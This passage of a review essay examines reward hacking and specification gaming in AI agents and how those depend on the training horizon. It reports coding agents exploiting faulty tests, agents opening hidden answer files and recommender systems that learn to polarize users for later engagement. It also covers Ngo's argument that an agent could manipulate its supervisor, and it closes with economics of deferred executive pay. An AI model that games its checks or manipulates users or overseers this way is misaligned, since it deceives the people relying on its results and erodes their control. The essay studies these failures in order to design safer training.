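Because the success rate was zero, the detected exploits would have gained the agents nothing under any horizon if developers had trained them on the rewards from these runs.

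### More reasoning before acting

A model can also reason for longer before it acts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested the same models on the same tasks with different reasoning budgets. Some models had limits of 2,480 or 16,000 tokens, and others used their developers' "low" and "high" settings. The eight test environments included coding problems with a faulty test and a sales assistant that could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

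All six models gamed their tasks more often with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. Two Claude models were also tested with no reasoning, and they gamed at least as often as with any other budget. The effect is weak and uneven, though this comparison is cleaner than most because only the budget changed. The settings did not include long coding tasks.

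### Task length as a stand-in for the horizon

| Study | What gets longer | What counts as gaming | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The reference program | Passing visible tests but failing held-out ones | Code per visible test, and the number of parts that must work together |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | The search | A public gain without a private one | The number of candidates compared |
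| Thaman | The chain of tasks | Recorded shortcuts | Opportunities, and hidden criteria from the fifth task |
| Roth and colleagues | The series of remembered games | Opening the hidden file | Knowledge of where the file is |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | The reasoning | An unintended action that scores well | Little, since the models and tasks are the same |

None of these comparisons changes the optimization horizon used in training, which can be shorter or longer than the task an agent is given. For example, an agent trained with a one-step horizon could work on a project for ten hours.

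Difficulty is the hardest factor to separate from length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since an agent that fails repeatedly can use 80 operations on a task that requires 20. A long run may therefore mean that the agent is struggling. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found more hacking on tasks that took models longer to solve, but they used solving time as a measure of difficulty. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) notes that a simple task, such as working through a list, can take many steps, while a hard one can take few.

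*InteractiveWorld* (2026) reduces the problem by measuring length from a reference solution and comparing tasks within the same family. It finds that agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, but notes that those tasks may also involve more searching or stricter constraints.

In the Wordle experiments, the researchers made the game harder by allowing fewer guesses, which also made it shorter. They made two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. This suggests that difficulty can encourage gaming even when tasks don't get longer, and that it may explain part of the effect the other studies attribute to task length.

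### An experiment that varies only the horizon

Some of the same studies do compare training methods. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the same architecture and initial training but then relied on reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. These results suggest that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the models in a pair can differ in many ways besides their horizon.

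A clean experiment would train identical copies of one model on the same tasks for the same amount of time, varying only the optimization horizon. Run length, reasoning budget, tests and available exploits would stay the same during and after training. The exploits should include single-step hacks, multi-step hacks and deferred-cost exploits, because the theory predicts that a longer horizon affects each type differently.

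The researchers would also have to distinguish gaming from incompetence. Planted files with automatic monitoring do this directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) instead plants a shortcut in the public data and leaves it out of the held-out data, so an agent that relies on the shortcut does well only on the public data. The copies being compared should also be about equally good at the honest task. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake incompetence for safety, as may have happened in Heath's runs.

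Coding tasks make this difficult because the reward often arrives only at the end, so the short-horizon copies would need an overseer's approval or rewards for progress. To keep the comparison fair, every other copy would have to receive the same signals. Suitable tasks are also scarce. According to *Tev* (2026), large collections of training tasks for agents contain only short tasks, and long tasks exist only in small test sets written by people.

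Two papers from late 2026 cover parts of such an experiment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) doubled training on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps, which barely changed the rate of hacking. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) comes closer because it trained agents at several horizons and tested them on the same tasks. On one task, the agent with the longest horizon had runs almost twice as long as those of an agent with half that horizon, and it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for the other agent. On another task, the longest-horizon agent often broke a working program while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

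That comparison measured success and persistence, not gaming. In some failed runs, the agent checked its program only roughly and stopped while errors remained. A researcher comparing results on visible and held-out tests could mistake this for reward hacking, so repeating the experiment with planted shortcuts would be more informative.

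## Slow influence on users and the limits of short-horizon training

Coding agents finish a task within hours, but a recommender system may serve the same user for years, and its choices of articles, videos or posts can gradually change what she wants to see. If the period over which its reward is measured is long enough, the system can earn reward by changing her preferences as well as by satisfying them.

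### From clicks to retention

According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on Spotify's recommendations, companies commonly train a model to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with an item, then show whatever has the highest predicted chance. Misleading headlines do well under this rule because the reader clicks before she discovers that the article doesn't deliver what was promised, and her disappointment comes too late to be measured. Ranking by engagement can also favour angry content. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

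Some companies have responded by lengthening the window. Spotify forecasts how strong a listener's habit with an item will become. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. Return visits are hard to train on because they come late and many recommendations contribute to them, so the researchers looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen, saving images and exploring related ones still predicted return, but clicks and light browsing across many topics no longer did.

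A Pinterest launch shows why the length of measurement matters. The company lowered the ranking of images that users were likely to open and abandon within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was falling among less active users. The company then reduced the threshold for these users to half a second, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both groups.

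Measuring retention for a month can expose a misleading headline if disappointed readers stop coming back. But retention is still only a proxy for how useful the service is, since a user may also return because the service has changed her interests to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy that maximizes long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph Farquhar and colleagues use for MONA. The diagram includes the user's interests, which the system cannot observe directly. A recommendation can change those interests, which affect later clicks, and those clicks count as reward.

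They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A feed that changes opinions purely as a side effect therefore doesn't exploit user tampering. Training only on the response to the current recommendation doesn't create an incentive to exploit it either, because the benefit comes through later clicks.

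Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left- or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. This was a simplified version of an effect found in studies of social media, in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

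Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the system shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it earns 12 clicks on average. If it begins with seven right-wing articles, these earn only 0.7 clicks but raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the limit. The remaining 23 articles then earn about 17, for a total of about 18. A system that counted only the next click would have no reason to show her the right-wing articles first.

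The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, and set γ to 0.999. It learned to show left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated users with new profiles the same way. It didn't try to polarize centrists, whose preferences could not change in the simulation.

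A much cruder system earned a similar reward by recommending the first ten articles at random and then staying with the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a safer policy earned about as much reward. But the random phase also included some opposing articles, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward the polarization added.

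A designer could instead reward the system according to a model of the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep relying on the outdated model and serve her badly.

### Preference shifts under short and long horizons

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also used simulation, comparing a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so they were easier to keep engaged.

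The researchers measured engagement using the preferences that users had at the time. They then calculated how engaging the same items would have been under users' initial preferences, and under the "natural" preferences that users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
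| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its choices had almost no value when judged by users' original preferences. The short-horizon recommender also shifted preferences, though less. Training on a short horizon removes the reward for changing users' preferences, but recommendations can still change them.

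The penalty made the last two measures part of the reward. It helped most with the long horizon, probably because avoiding a slow change also requires looking ahead. But it lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement below that of the original myopic one, so a company that earns money from engagement would have a reason to reject the penalty.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate its users, so their figures don't indicate how large the effect is on real services. Real users may also resist manipulation. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences, and derive conditions under which this leaves them better off even though they consume less.

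### Evidence from real feeds

Recent field experiments show that feeds can influence people, but they don't show that feed algorithms have learned through training to do so for later reward. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable.

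Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the switch. A test that only switched the algorithm off would therefore have missed its influence. The experiment detected no effect on partisanship, and according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), neither switch affected hostility between supporters of different parties.

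These results don't establish user tampering, because a feed that maximized only immediate engagement could have the same effects. Researchers would need to show that the algorithm increased later engagement by changing people's views, and that its training had favoured certain posts for this reason.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three studies of video recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage. But studies of brief exposure cannot rule out an influence that builds up over months. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that experiments on individuals can also miss changes that spread between people. Influence and engagement may also be separable, since *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 people,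 reports reducing polarization without sacrificing engagement.

### Hidden incentives

Returning to a short horizon may not be enough to prevent user tampering, even with γ set to 0, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner doesn't learn it. A myopic algorithm can hide the incentive to change users, but a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it again.

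Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test because it shows that the agent isn't sacrificing present reward to improve its future situation.

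The myopic learner almost always passed when Krueger and colleagues trained it by itself. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, the loop ranks the learners by their reward at the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their learning rates. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still training with γ = 0.

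Each learner's own training pushed it towards defection. But an established defector earned −0.5 and an established cooperator earned 0, so the outer loop copied the cooperator. A cooperator that began to defect earned 0.5 once and then earned less than the cooperators. The loop could therefore favour cooperation even when it selected learners after every step.

A myopic learner can also fail without an outer loop. When the researchers ran Q-learning with γ = 0, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and appeared more rewarding than it was. This happened only with a particular starting condition.

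In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. The recommenders learned only to predict clicks. With population-based training, they became accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, they caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it. Any recommender changes readers' interests somewhat in this simulation, so population-based training was responsible only for the difference.

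The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage in the ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every step. In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable there because the groups of readers diverge and the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another.

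### Product tests and retraining as outer loops

Ordinary product development can work similarly. Suppose a company trains 20 click predictors, gives each its own group of users for a quarter, and keeps the one whose users are most active at the end. None of the predictors receives a reward for what happens after the next click. But if one happens to steer its users towards interests that keep them active, the company will select it and build the next versions from it. The whole process then has a horizon of at least three months.

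Pinterest's process has some of these features. Its ranking models are trained to predict actions from recorded behaviour. Wang and colleagues choose the rewards by how they relate to users' later return, and compare them in tests of three to four weeks. They report no manipulation, but anything that brings users back does well in such tests, whether or not the engineers understand why it works.

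The pressure is probably weaker than in population-based training, because companies compare fewer versions and engineers design many of the differences. But a company can repeat the process for years. Context swapping would be hard to apply, since it would mean constantly moving users between versions. The company runs the test to find out which version makes users return, and it could no longer tell if users kept switching.

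Retraining can create an outer loop without any planned tests. People tend to publish a language model's answers when they find them useful, and developers later collect this text to train new models. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that training only on accepted answers is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Nobody has to specify this reward, so it may conflict with the model's safety training without anyone noticing.

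In their experiments, a program that checked plans took the place of users. Over five generations, the number of solved tasks roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and increased fivefold for planning the work of Mars rovers. This shows that such a loop can improve skills, but the experiments didn't test for manipulation. The horizon of a real loop would depend on when people judge the answers. If they publish advice because it sounds convincing, the loop rewards immediate appeal, as training chatbots on immediate ratings does. If they wait to see whether the advice works, later consequences count too.

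### Approval that looks far ahead

Even without an outer loop, the judgement that replaces long-term reward can restore long-term incentives. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this argument against myopic training in 2020. He first pointed out that such training handicaps the supervisor, who must rate every action in advance. She has to judge a speech from the draft, for example, instead of waiting for the audience's reaction. He saw no safety benefit that clearly justified this handicap.

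Ngo showed that any approval function M, which gives a score M(s, a) to action a in state s, corresponds to an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ an action available there. The subtracted terms cancel when the agent adds up its future rewards, much as in potential-based shaping. A long-horizon agent trained on R therefore has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on M. If M accurately forecasts the total measured reward, the myopic agent will also learn to prepare multi-step hacks.

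Defenders of myopic training replied that mistakes matter more than this equivalence. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to, because a person would have to approve the steps of the plan. In CoastRunners, for example, nobody would have approved of steering the boat in circles. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices a bad step can also penalize it in ordinary training.

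The later MONA experiments partly support both sides. Noisy approval mostly made the one-step agent fail at its task rather than tamper, but approval based on an action's consequences brought back the loan hack.

Ngo also argued that predicting consequences can expose the supervisor to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in the book. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest, and if her prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may influence her. Ngo doubted that a supervisor with less detailed predictions could supervise other complex plans, such as building a rocket, where she would have to know months ahead which bolts it needs.

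One response was to use a supervisor more capable than the agent, such as a person assisted by other AI systems. Another was to train the agent to imitate the supervisor, so that nobody has to judge the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo accepted that imitation might avoid this form of manipulation but doubted that it would produce agents as capable as those trained by other methods.

Ngo was less worried about agents interfering directly with the training software, because they would be unlikely to discover how to do so by accident. This reasoning doesn't apply to recommenders, since every recommendation may influence the user a little and training can reinforce whatever influence increases the reward. He acknowledged that this gradual process made the argument for myopic training more persuasive when people provide the feedback.

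Both sides largely agreed that myopic training can still produce a model that thinks more than one step ahead. To choose an action that the supervisor will approve of, the model may have to work out where that action leads, and so it may learn to plan. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. Such a model might plan for consequences that its training never rewarded. Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to a largely long-horizon process.

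## The theory of when to pay for work whose results appear late

A board that pays its factory manager at the end of year one knows little about whether she kept up the maintenance. If it waits, each further year without a breakdown is more evidence that she did. But the manager values distant money less than money now, so the board has to promise her more the longer it waits. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out when the board should stop waiting and pay.

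### Likelihood ratios and impatience

In the model, an agent acts once, at the start, and chooses between a diligent action and a careless one. The diligent action requires Δk more effort. Her employer, the principal, cannot see her choice but observes signals about it over time, such as defaults or breakdowns. The principal can pay her a bonus at any date, based on all the signals so far, but cannot fine her.

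The agent discounts future money at a higher yearly rate than the principal does, and Δr is the difference between the two rates. A bonus paid after t years therefore costs the principal e^(Δr·t) dollars for every dollar it is worth to the agent at the start. With Δr = 0.1, that is $1.65 after five years. If the agent were as patient as the principal and did not mind risk, the principal would never lose by waiting for all the evidence before paying.

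The principal judges a record by comparing how probable it is after each action. If the record has probability p_H after diligence and p_L after carelessness, Hoffmann and colleagues write the likelihood ratio as

1 − p_L/p_H

A value of 0 means the record is equally probable whether the agent was careful or careless, so it is not evidence of either. A value of 1 means a careless agent could not have produced the record, and a negative value is evidence of carelessness.

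The record that best indicates diligent work may include a failure. In an example from the 2019 working paper version, careless work succeeds half the time in every period, while diligent work succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. A failure followed by a success has a likelihood ratio of about 0.33, while two successes have a ratio of −0.35. A bonus for early success would therefore reward careless work, just as an annual profit bonus rewards the maintenance cut.

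A principal facing a risk-neutral agent should pay only for the record of signals with the highest likelihood ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues define informativeness, I(t), as the highest likelihood ratio that any record can reach by date t. Informativeness never falls over time, even though a late signal, such as a share price, may be noisier than an early one, because the principal can always ignore new signals.

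A bonus worth B to a diligent agent is worth only B·p_L/p_H to a careless one, so diligence gains her B·I(t). This gain has to cover Δk, which makes the smallest sufficient bonus worth Δk/I(t). Its cost to the principal is

Δk · e^(Δr·t) / I(t)

and this is lowest at the date when

d log I(t)/dt = Δr

The principal should wait to pay as long as informativeness is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of the agent's impatience. Because only the growth rate of informativeness matters for the date, making every record half as informative would double the required bonus but leave the best date unchanged.

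### Fast and slow information

Suppose machines break down at a constant yearly rate, and neglect raises that rate by g. Then the most informative record is "no breakdown so far", and I(t) = 1 − e^(−gt). The condition above gives a best payment date of ln(1 + g/Δr)/g.

In one factory, neglect raises the breakdown rate from 0.1 to 1.1 a year, so evidence arrives fast. In another, neglect raises it only from 0.1 to 0.2. In both, diligence costs the manager $10,000 and Δr is 0.1.

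| Year of payment | Fast: informativeness | Fast: cost of bonus | Slow: informativeness | Slow: cost of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 17.5 | 0.10 | 116.1 |
| 2.4 | 0.91 | 14.0 | 0.21 | 59.6 |
| 6.9 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 40.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 44.8 | 0.78 | 57.7 |

The best time to pay is after 2.4 years in the fast factory and 6.9 years in the slow one. Even then, the slow factory's board pays almost three times as much as the fast factory's, because a careless manager has a good chance of getting through seven years without a breakdown.

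With constant breakdown rates, the best payment date is never later than 1/Δr, or ten years here, however slowly the evidence arrives. If instead neglected machines always failed in year four and maintained ones never did, the board should pay in year four, because that is when it could first tell from the record whether the machines had been maintained.

### Outside offers and a second payment date

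So far the board has been free to choose the size of the bonus, and could promise less when it had better evidence. But if the manager has a good offer elsewhere, the board has to match it whatever it learns. It then pays at the earliest date that still gives her enough reason to be diligent.

Suppose another firm offers her a job worth 15 after deducting the effort it requires. Her package must then be worth 25, with 15 to match the offer and 10 to compensate her for being diligent, and the informativeness must reach 10/25, or 0.4. This takes about half a year in the fast factory and 5.1 years in the slow one. In both cases she is paid sooner than she would be without the offer.

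If evidence arrives in bursts, the board may now want two payment dates. Suppose informativeness rises to 0.2 after one year and stays there until it jumps to 0.8 after eight, and the manager's package requires an average of 0.5. A single payment would have to wait until year eight and would cost the board 2.23 times what the package is worth to her. Paying half of that worth in year one and half in year eight also gives an average of 0.5, but costs the board only 1.67 times the package's worth.

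Hoffmann and colleagues find that the best contract for a risk-neutral agent has at most two payment dates, and just one when the agent's outside offer is too low to matter. Each date offers a combination of informativeness and cost, and the cheapest way to reach a given average informativeness is always to use one combination or mix two. A risk-averse agent prefers smoother pay, so her employer should spread it over more dates and outcomes and demand stronger evidence of diligence for later payments.

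### When regulators require a longer wait

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators in many countries made banks hold back bonuses for several years, expecting bankers to take more care if their pay stayed at risk for longer. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, point out that this expectation leaves out how shareholders will rewrite the contracts.

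In their model, a banker's diligence in managing risk permanently lowers the bank's failure rate. Shareholders want too little diligence because taxpayers bear part of the loss when a bank fails. A deferral rule doesn't change that incentive. Shareholders can still obtain any level of diligence by adjusting the bonus and the salary, but the rule makes some levels more expensive, much as a tax would. The rule increases diligence only if it lowers the cost of high diligence relative to low diligence.

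A moderate rule raises diligence when bankers have good outside offers. These offers fix the value of the pay package, so shareholders who want more diligence have to pay later, when the evidence is better. Suppose shareholders would have chosen a level of diligence that calls for payment after three years, but the regulator requires four. They can avoid the extra cost by choosing the higher level of diligence for which four years is the best date anyway.

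When outside offers are poor, shareholders can also obtain more diligence with a larger bonus, and the effect of the rule depends on how information arrives. If failure rates are constant and diligence can vary by small amounts, the best payment date is 1/Δr for every level of diligence. With a Δr of 0.1, shareholders would choose ten years. A rule that requires a slightly longer delay has almost no effect, but one that requires twenty years raises the cost of bonuses by 36% at every level of diligence. Because more diligence requires a larger bonus, that 36% is a larger sum when diligence is higher, so shareholders save money by settling for less diligence. Under some other patterns of failure, even a slight extension reduces diligence.

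In the model, a long enough deferral always backfires, regardless of outside offers. The cost of delaying a large bonus eventually outweighs every other effect, so the diligence that shareholders choose to pay for falls towards zero.

Clawbacks, which let a bank take back a bonus after a failure, add nothing if they cover only bonuses. Shareholders who have to wait until year four to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving until then. If the banker has good outside offers and the required wait is long, they will also move part of her pay into salary, which the clawback does not cover. Extending clawbacks to salary prevents this and can increase diligence if her outside offers are good enough.

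*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) presents an earlier model with a similar result but a different mechanism. In this model, a banker must both find deals and screen them. If finding deals requires strong incentives, the bank pays some of her bonus immediately, regardless of how the deals turn out. A deferral rule forces the bank to delay this payment, so the bank has reason to tie it to the deals' later performance, which makes extra diligence cheaper to obtain. If finding deals requires only weak incentives, the bank pays no such immediate bonus, and the rule can reduce diligence. The rule is also more likely to reduce diligence when the bank already bears most of the risk itself.

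In a 2021 post about their work, Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should first make shareholders put up more of a bank's capital. Shareholders with more to lose have their own reasons to reward diligence, and they know more than a regulator about when the evidence arrives. This advice depends on the assumption that bankers do what shareholders want. The models also leave out tampering, since a banker in them can improve her record only by being diligent.

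### The share price as a shortcut

A share price seems to remove the need to wait, because it reflects what investors already expect a company to earn later. If investors foresee the damage from cutting maintenance, a manager who owns shares loses money at once, as with the engineer's valuation of the factory.

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-sighted management is a problem mainly when managers own too little stock. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that such short-sightedness can arise even when investors are fully rational, and that it gets worse the more managers care about the current stock price.

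In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody observes the two separately, so investors forecast future earnings from current and past ones. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount b, which lowers next year's earnings by c(b). Stein calls this borrowing from future earnings. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the discount rate on the company's stock, and each further dollar costs more because the manager must give up better and better projects.

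The borrowing has to be hard to see. Investors would notice if a company cancelled a new factory, but they can't easily tell when it spends less on looking after clients, because that spending looks like any other operating expense. Skipped maintenance is also hard to see.

Each year the manager sells a fraction π of her shares and keeps the rest. An extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast for every later year by α, which adds α/r to the value of the company. She borrows until

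c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) · (1 + πα/r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. If π is 0, this equals 1 + r and she borrows nothing.

Suppose r is 10%, π is one twelfth and α is 0.3. The formula gives 1.5, so she gives up projects that return as much as 50% to raise this year's earnings. If she sells a quarter of her shares instead, the formula gives about 2.57. For a start-up whose current earnings reveal little about its future, α might be 0.03, and with π at one twelfth the formula gives only 1.23. Stein uses this difference to explain why investors tolerate losses at young technology companies while managers of mature firms feel pressure over each year's results.

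### Why no manager can afford to stop

As an example of the trap, let the cost be c(b) = 1.1b + 0.05b², in millions of dollars. At the values above, the manager borrows 4 every year and loses 5.2 because of the previous year's borrowing. Reported earnings are therefore always 1.2 below what the company could have earned. Investors expect this, add the 1.2 back, and value the company correctly given what its manager is doing.

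Now suppose she stops for one year. Reported earnings fall by 4, but investors still assume that she borrowed as usual, so they take the fall as bad news about the business and value it at 12 less. For simplicity, suppose she starts the year owning the whole company. She loses 4 in dividends and another 1 on the twelfth of her shares that she sells. Next year's earnings are 5.2 higher, but she owns only eleven twelfths of the shares by then, so her gain after discounting is about 4.3, less than the 5 she gave up.

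Everyone would be better off if managers never borrowed and investors never expected it. But if investors believed the reported figures, the first dollar borrowed would bring the manager $1.25 and cost her about 92 cents, so she would start borrowing again. Stein compares this with the prisoner's dilemma.

Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which Jensen took as a sign that managers do not sacrifice investment to please the market. Stein replies that a manager who accepts only projects returning 50% has especially good news to announce when she finds one, so the price rise does not show that she is investing enough.

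One of Stein's cases fits the theory, though it covers only one company. From 1980 the chipmaker Analog Devices financed small technology firms through a subsidiary, and their losses did not appear in its earnings. In 1985 a change in accounting standards required the company to include them. Its investments in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research continued to grow. However, the venture expenses had their own line in the accounts, so investors could tell them apart from ordinary costs. The company may also have had other reasons to cut back.

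In Stein's model, the distortion disappears only when the manager stops caring about the current share price. Requiring her to hold her shares longer lowers π, the weight she puts on that price, but she then has to wait for the earnings themselves.

### Manipulation before a departure

Longer holding periods protect the company less as the manager's departure approaches. Suppose she runs the factory for ten years and a maintenance cut takes four years to cause a breakdown. If she cuts maintenance in any of her last four years, the breakdown happens after she has left.

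Stein takes the manager's pay as given. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, instead look for the contract that maximizes the value of the firm when a risk-averse chief executive can work hard and manipulate results. Paying for performance in a given year encourages effort that year and deters earlier manipulation, because the damage from it may show up by then. But it also encourages manipulation that year.

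If manipulation were impossible, the best contract would link pay to performance equally strongly in every year. When manipulation is possible, such a contract leads to far too much of it in the final years. The best contract then relies less on short-term incentives and more on long-term ones, and incentives vest at an increasing rate over the executive's tenure. Good news about results brings vesting forward, and bad news delays it. Even under this contract, manipulation increases as the executive's departure approaches.

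Tying a manager's pay to results after she leaves helps. If the factory manager's pay depended on results in the two years after she left, it would reflect the damage from her cuts in years seven and eight. Extending the period to four years would include the damage from all her cuts. To deter manipulation before retirement, the economist Alex Edmans and his co-authors proposed an account, partly invested in the firm's stock, that pays out gradually during a chief executive's employment and after it ends.

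Marinovic and Varas argue that removing all manipulation in this way would cost the firm too much. After the executive leaves, results depend on her successor and on luck, and the firm has to compensate her for that risk although it no longer needs her effort. A contract that tolerates some manipulation can also use stronger incentives and obtain more effort. They conclude that most deferred pay should vest while the executive is still in the job, and that long-term incentives should be strongest at the start and weaken towards the end. The contract should also include some pay that vests after she leaves, but only as a partial remedy for manipulation.

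These calculations would change if the board might replace the executive early. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, finds that long vesting periods can then encourage short-termism. An executive who would lose her unvested options if dismissed has a strong reason to produce good results quickly, even at the company's later expense.

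## What executives do as their shares vest

When a chief executive's shares are vesting, she can soon sell them, so she cares more about the current share price. If she cuts investment in the same quarter, the vesting may be the reason. But the company may also have run out of good projects, which would give her a reason both to invest less and to sell. Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't.

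### Why vesting dates are useful

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked at when executives' shares and options were due to vest, rather than when executives sold them. Boards usually set the vesting schedule when they make a grant, and most grants take three to five years to vest in full. A board that granted shares in 2005 could hardly have known which quarter of 2008 would be short of good projects. Vesting therefore changes how much a chief executive cares about the current share price at times largely unrelated to the company's current opportunities. She also knows the date in advance and can prepare for it.

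The method works only if vesting leads executives to sell, and they have several reasons to. Much of their wealth depends on one company, they owe tax when shares vest, and many boards require a minimum holding that only vested shares can satisfy. In quarters when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares, or 16% of the average amount sold.

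The sample, drawn from pay data for 2006 to 2010, contained 26,724 observations, each covering one chief executive of a US company in one quarter. On average, equity worth $785,000 vested per quarter, but nothing vested in 62% of quarters. Because of this variation, the researchers could compare the same company in quarters with a lot of vesting and quarters with little or none.

### Cuts in investment

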